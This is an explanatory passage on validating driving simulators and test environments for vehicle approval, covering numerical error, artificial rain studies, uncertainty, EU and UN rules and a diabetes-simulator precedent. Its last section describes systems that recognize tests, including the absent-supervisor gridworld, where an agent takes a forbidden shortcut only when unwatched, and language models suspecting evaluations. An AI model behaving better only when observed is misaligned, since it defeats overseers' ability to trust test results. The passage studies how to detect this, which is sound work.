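Engineers next check whether the program solves its equations correctly, which is a separate question from whether the equations describe a real car. Suppose the simulator updates ten times a second, and each time it first reduces the speed and then moves the car at the reduced speed. It will calculate a braking distance of about 9.7 m, more than half a metre short of the exact answer of 10.3 m. With 100 updates a second, the error shrinks to about 6 cm.

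The 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to document checks of this kind, including comparisons with exact solutions where these exist. They must also estimate numerical errors and look for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. If a simulator uses random numbers, engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly so that they can investigate failures.

### Comparing artificial rain with real rain

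The third step compares the model with measurements. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example for the rain in the pedestrian claim. It examines a test lane where overhead nozzles spray water. Although the water is real, the spray only simulates rain and can be wrong in the same ways as a software simulation.

Test sites usually describe their rain by the setting on the equipment, which can be far from the actual rate. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at a German site where a setting of 50 mm/h produced about 31 mm/h on average. A car that passed "at 50 mm/h" there would have passed in much lighter rain, so the result would give false confidence.

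The researchers set their own spray to drizzle and used a laser instrument to record the size and speed of the drops at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. They compared these records with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. In real rain, larger drops fall faster, but in some places in the spray, size and speed were only weakly related. The spray also contained many small, slow drops.

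A car drives through many points, so Xia and colleagues scored whole paths along the lane. Each point i has a rainfall R_i and a realism score w_i, which is higher if the drops resemble those in real rain of the same intensity. The equivalent rainfall of a path is the weighted average

R = (sum of w_i · R_i) / (sum of w_i)

For example, a point with 6 mm/h of rain and a realism score of 0.6 and a point with 12 mm/h and a score of 0.2 give an equivalent rainfall of 7.5 mm/h, whereas the plain average is 9 mm/h.

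Finally, they placed a dummy 20 m from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They counted the laser points returned from the dummy, measured their brightness, and compared both with recordings of the same type of lidar and dummy in real rain.

| Path | Average rain (mm/h) | Equivalent rain (mm/h) | Realism of drops | Lidar compared with real rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
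| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Too many points |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | At or below the low end |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | At or below the low end |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Closer to the normal range |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Far too many points |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Closer to the normal range |

The same setting produced more than twice as much rain on Path II as on Path V. Path V had the most realistic drops, yet the lidar received far more points from the dummy there than it does in real rain. A detection test on Path V could therefore make the car look safer than it is, while tests on Paths II and III might make it look less safe than it is. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI.

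The same two paths also came out best on simpler measures of how evenly the rain fell, so the study supports checking the sensor's response more strongly than it supports the full scoring method. The ± figures are standard errors enlarged by factors that the researchers chose, so they are not confidence intervals. On Path IV, the standard deviation of the rain from point to point was about 1.9 mm/h, six times the stated ±0.31.

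This study supports one part of the pedestrian claim, that the spray on certain paths affects a lidar's view of a person 20 m away roughly as real rain does. It involved no braking, and the manufacturer would still have to check the cameras, the recognition software, the brakes and the grip of wet tyres. The regulation allows manufacturers to validate the models of the surroundings, sensors and vehicle separately or together. Separate checks make errors easier to find, but a combined check is needed to catch problems such as a late detection on a slippery road.

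### How uncertain is the margin?

The car in the example stops 8 m short on average, but none of the three inputs is exactly known. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 m for the recognition distance, 0.1 s for the delay and 0.7 m/s² for the deceleration. Their effects on the margin are about 3 m, 1.1 m and 1.2 m. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

√(3² + 1.1² + 1.2²) ≈ 3.4 m

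With a normal distribution, the margin falls below zero in about 0.9% of cases, so the car just meets the 99% requirement.

Recognition distance accounts for more than three-quarters of the variance. A manufacturer with money for one more experiment should therefore measure recognition in rain rather than buy a better brake model. This breakdown of the variance is a simple sensitivity analysis, which the regulation also requires.

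The independence assumption is doubtful, because heavier rain makes the pedestrian harder to see and the road more slippery. If recognition distance and deceleration have a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation rises to 3.9 m and the failure rate to about 2%. The car then fails the requirement, even though the distribution of each input is unchanged.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. If recognition distance varies from one shower to the next, 0.9% means that the car hits about one pedestrian in 110. If the distance is constant but the engineers don't know it well, 0.9% is the chance that their design is wrong and the car hits pedestrians regularly. The regulation's terms for these two kinds are aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and it calls for manufacturers to separate them. More measurements can reduce only the epistemic kind. Where the results remain uncertain,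 the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

### Limiting the claim

The last step restricts the claim to the conditions the engineers checked. Xia and colleagues' records of real rain stop at 20 mm/h. Jtown, a Japanese test site, offers artificial rain of 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, so the records could not be used to check whether any of it is realistic.

Extrapolating the claim to a downpour would be risky. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, the number of lidar points on a target fell as artificial rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters had changed the nozzles between settings, so the recovery probably came from the equipment rather than from lidar penetrating very heavy rain more easily.

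After all five steps, the manufacturer might be able to claim that the car stops for an unobstructed adult in daylight, in rain of 8 to 12 mm/h, on one type of road surface. Night, children, hidden pedestrians and heavier rain each need separate evidence. The operational design domain should exclude any conditions that remain unchecked, and the car must then detect when it is raining too hard to continue.

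### What European approval requires

The 2022 regulation puts these steps into law. Manufacturers must write a "simulation handbook" that documents their models, data, assumptions, checks and known limitations. They must also store every version of the simulation software that produced data for certification, so that an inspector can trace a result to the version used.

Approval cannot rest on computer simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a few known tests. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on the car's safety in use and show that it is consistent with the earlier assessment.

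The regulation's weak point is that it sets no numerical standard for the simulator's accuracy. The manufacturer chooses how closely simulation and reality must agree, and justifies the choice. This is understandable, since a lidar model and a tyre model need different tolerances, but it leaves a lot to the inspector's skill. The authority may run physical tests to check the simulator, but it may not substitute its own judgment for the manufacturer's on the expertise of the simulation team.

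The regulation covers operators much less thoroughly than machines. If the automation depends on remote staff, the manufacturer's scenarios must include hazards that arise from the remote functions. The vehicle must also record its requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs. But no test on the minimum list measures how quickly or how well an operator responds, and the regulation names only models of the surroundings, sensors and vehicle for validation. A manufacturer could validate all of these models and still assume that a remote operator answers at once. Boeing made a similar, mistaken assumption about pilots when it assessed the 737 MAX.

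The European Commission's 2026 amendment adds the override tests for automated valet parking but leaves the credibility rules as they were.

### The UN rules and Euro NCAP

The new UN rules are not yet in force. The formal notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June 2026 vote.

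These rules depend less on fixed tests than the European ones do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

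UN News reports that the credibility criteria apply to test environments in general, including virtual ones. That wording is sensible because a test track with unrealistic rain can produce misleading results as easily as a simulation can. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

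Assessors carry out their own confirmatory tests under the UN rules. Proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can do. This is more permissive than the European list of tests that an authority must conduct or witness. A confirmatory test run on the manufacturer's own simulator could repeat the manufacturer's errors, so it would be a much weaker check than a drive on a wet track.

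An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs shows that the UN draft includes a clause about whether an operator's gaze is directed at the area relevant to driving. The clause is relevant to an operator who may have to take over from inside the car, but it doesn't help with remote staff. Looking at the road is also easier to measure than understanding what is happening there.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, uses simulation more narrowly. In its virtual tests of far-side crashes, where the impact comes from the side opposite the occupant, the manufacturer's simulation must reproduce physical tests before it can cover further variations of the crash. The simulated occupant is a crash-test dummy, so these tests contain no operator. Euro NCAP separately rates systems that detect a distracted or drowsy driver. For approval, the 2022 regulation also lets manufacturers use Euro NCAP's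 physical scenarios as guidance for demonstrating that a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists.

| | Role of simulation | Main check on the simulation | What it asks about operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU regulation | Supports approval, never alone | Handbook, with optional physical tests by the authority | Defined roles and records, but no minimum test of their responses |
| UN rules | Evidence alongside track and road tests | Credibility criteria for test environments | Includes a clause on where a person looks |
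| Euro NCAP's virtual crash tests | Adds variations of a crash | Agreement with physical tests | Nothing; driver monitoring has its own rating |

### A simulator in place of animals

The strongest precedent for accepting simulation comes from medicine, where autonomous controllers dose insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. These people make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and would otherwise have to dose it themselves. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious within hours. The controller reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes.

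In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of such controllers. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) describe it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) whose metabolisms span the variation among real patients. It also simulates glucose sensor errors and how pumps deliver insulin.

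The FDA accepted good simulator results only as grounds for a small, supervised trial with people, not for selling the device. The simulator also only had to be better than the animal tests it replaced. Tests on a few healthy or artificially diabetic animals reveal little about how a controller copes with a child who is unusually sensitive to insulin, whereas the simulator could include many such children. It is much harder for a driving simulator to provide better evidence than the road trials it replaces.

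The first human results were encouraging. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev et al., 2010) reports on a trial of a controller designed entirely in simulation in less than six months. Twenty adults each spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic, one with the controller and one with their usual treatment under a doctor's supervision. With the controller, they had 5 episodes of low glucose at night instead of 23, and spent 78% of the night in the target range instead of 64%.

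This showed that a controller developed on virtual patients could work in real ones, but not that the simulator predicts individual patients accurately. The first version also needed a better model of low glucose, the most immediate danger of an automatic pump. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) presents a revision with an improved model, because later research had shown that insulin acts differently when glucose is low. The regulator had accepted the simulator five years before its developers submitted this correction, which was tolerable because doctors were watching the first human volunteers.

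Researchers needed larger trials to learn how automatic insulin delivery works at home. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 people to an automatic system and 56 to a sensor and pump without automatic control. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the automatic system and stayed at 59% in the other group. One person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous consequence of too little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. A simulation in which the pump always delivers the commanded dose would not produce that event.

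The patient is also the operator, who tells the system about meals, responds to alarms and replaces the tubing. Virtual patients eat on a scripted schedule, so only the home trial could show whether people would still do these tasks after six months.

Simulation worked well here because researchers knew a great deal about glucose and insulin, could compare the model with patient measurements, and used the model to decide whether a closely monitored trial could begin. Developers of robots and cars could likewise use simulation to get permission for the next, slightly riskier test.

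### Systems that recognize a test

Even a perfect physical model can't make a test valid if the system behaves differently during tests. Leike and colleagues cite the diesel emissions scandal as a real example. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory had tested real cars, so more realistic equipment would not have helped unless it also removed the signs of a test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

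A program can learn such behaviour without anybody intending it. Leike and colleagues show how in a gridworld called the absent-supervisor environment. The agent can take a long route to the goal or a shortcut over a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present and none otherwise.

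Suppose the long route takes d extra steps, each of which loses 1 point. If d is less than 30, an agent that maximizes reward takes the long route under supervision and the shortcut when alone. The hidden performance score deducts 30 points for the shortcut in both cases, because the designers want the agent to avoid the tile whether or not anyone is watching.

Random inspections work only if the agent can't tell when they happen. Suppose the agent can't see the supervisor, who is present with probability q. The shortcut would then carry an average penalty of 30q points, so the agent would avoid it whenever 30q is greater than d. With a detour of 4 steps, supervising just over 13% of episodes would be enough. But if the agent can see the supervisor, supervising even 99% of episodes leaves it free to take the shortcut in the other 1%.

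Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as one remedy. Another is to penalize the agent during training according to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In this gridworld, it is 1 bit if the agent's route always reveals whether the supervisor is there, and 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both cases. To apply this penalty, developers must know which signs of supervision the agent uses. A driving program might respond to the unnaturally clean images of a simulator or the foam edges of a pedestrian dummy, which nobody would have labelled as signs of supervision.

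The concern also applies to language models, some of which have said during evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of safety, although the suspicion doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of it.

The most direct check is to compare behaviour in announced tests with behaviour in similar situations with no sign of a test. If a delivery robot fails to give way to people once in 200 test encounters but ten times in 200 ordinary ones, the difference is probably not due to chance. Either the robot recognizes the test or the test is easier than the street, and both would undermine the test result. European law requires a yearly comparison between cars' approval results and their performance in use, which could reveal a similar gap.

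This works well for common situations such as giving way. It is much harder for emergencies, because testers can't secretly stage a near-crash with a real pedestrian, and it may take years for enough emergencies to occur in ordinary use.
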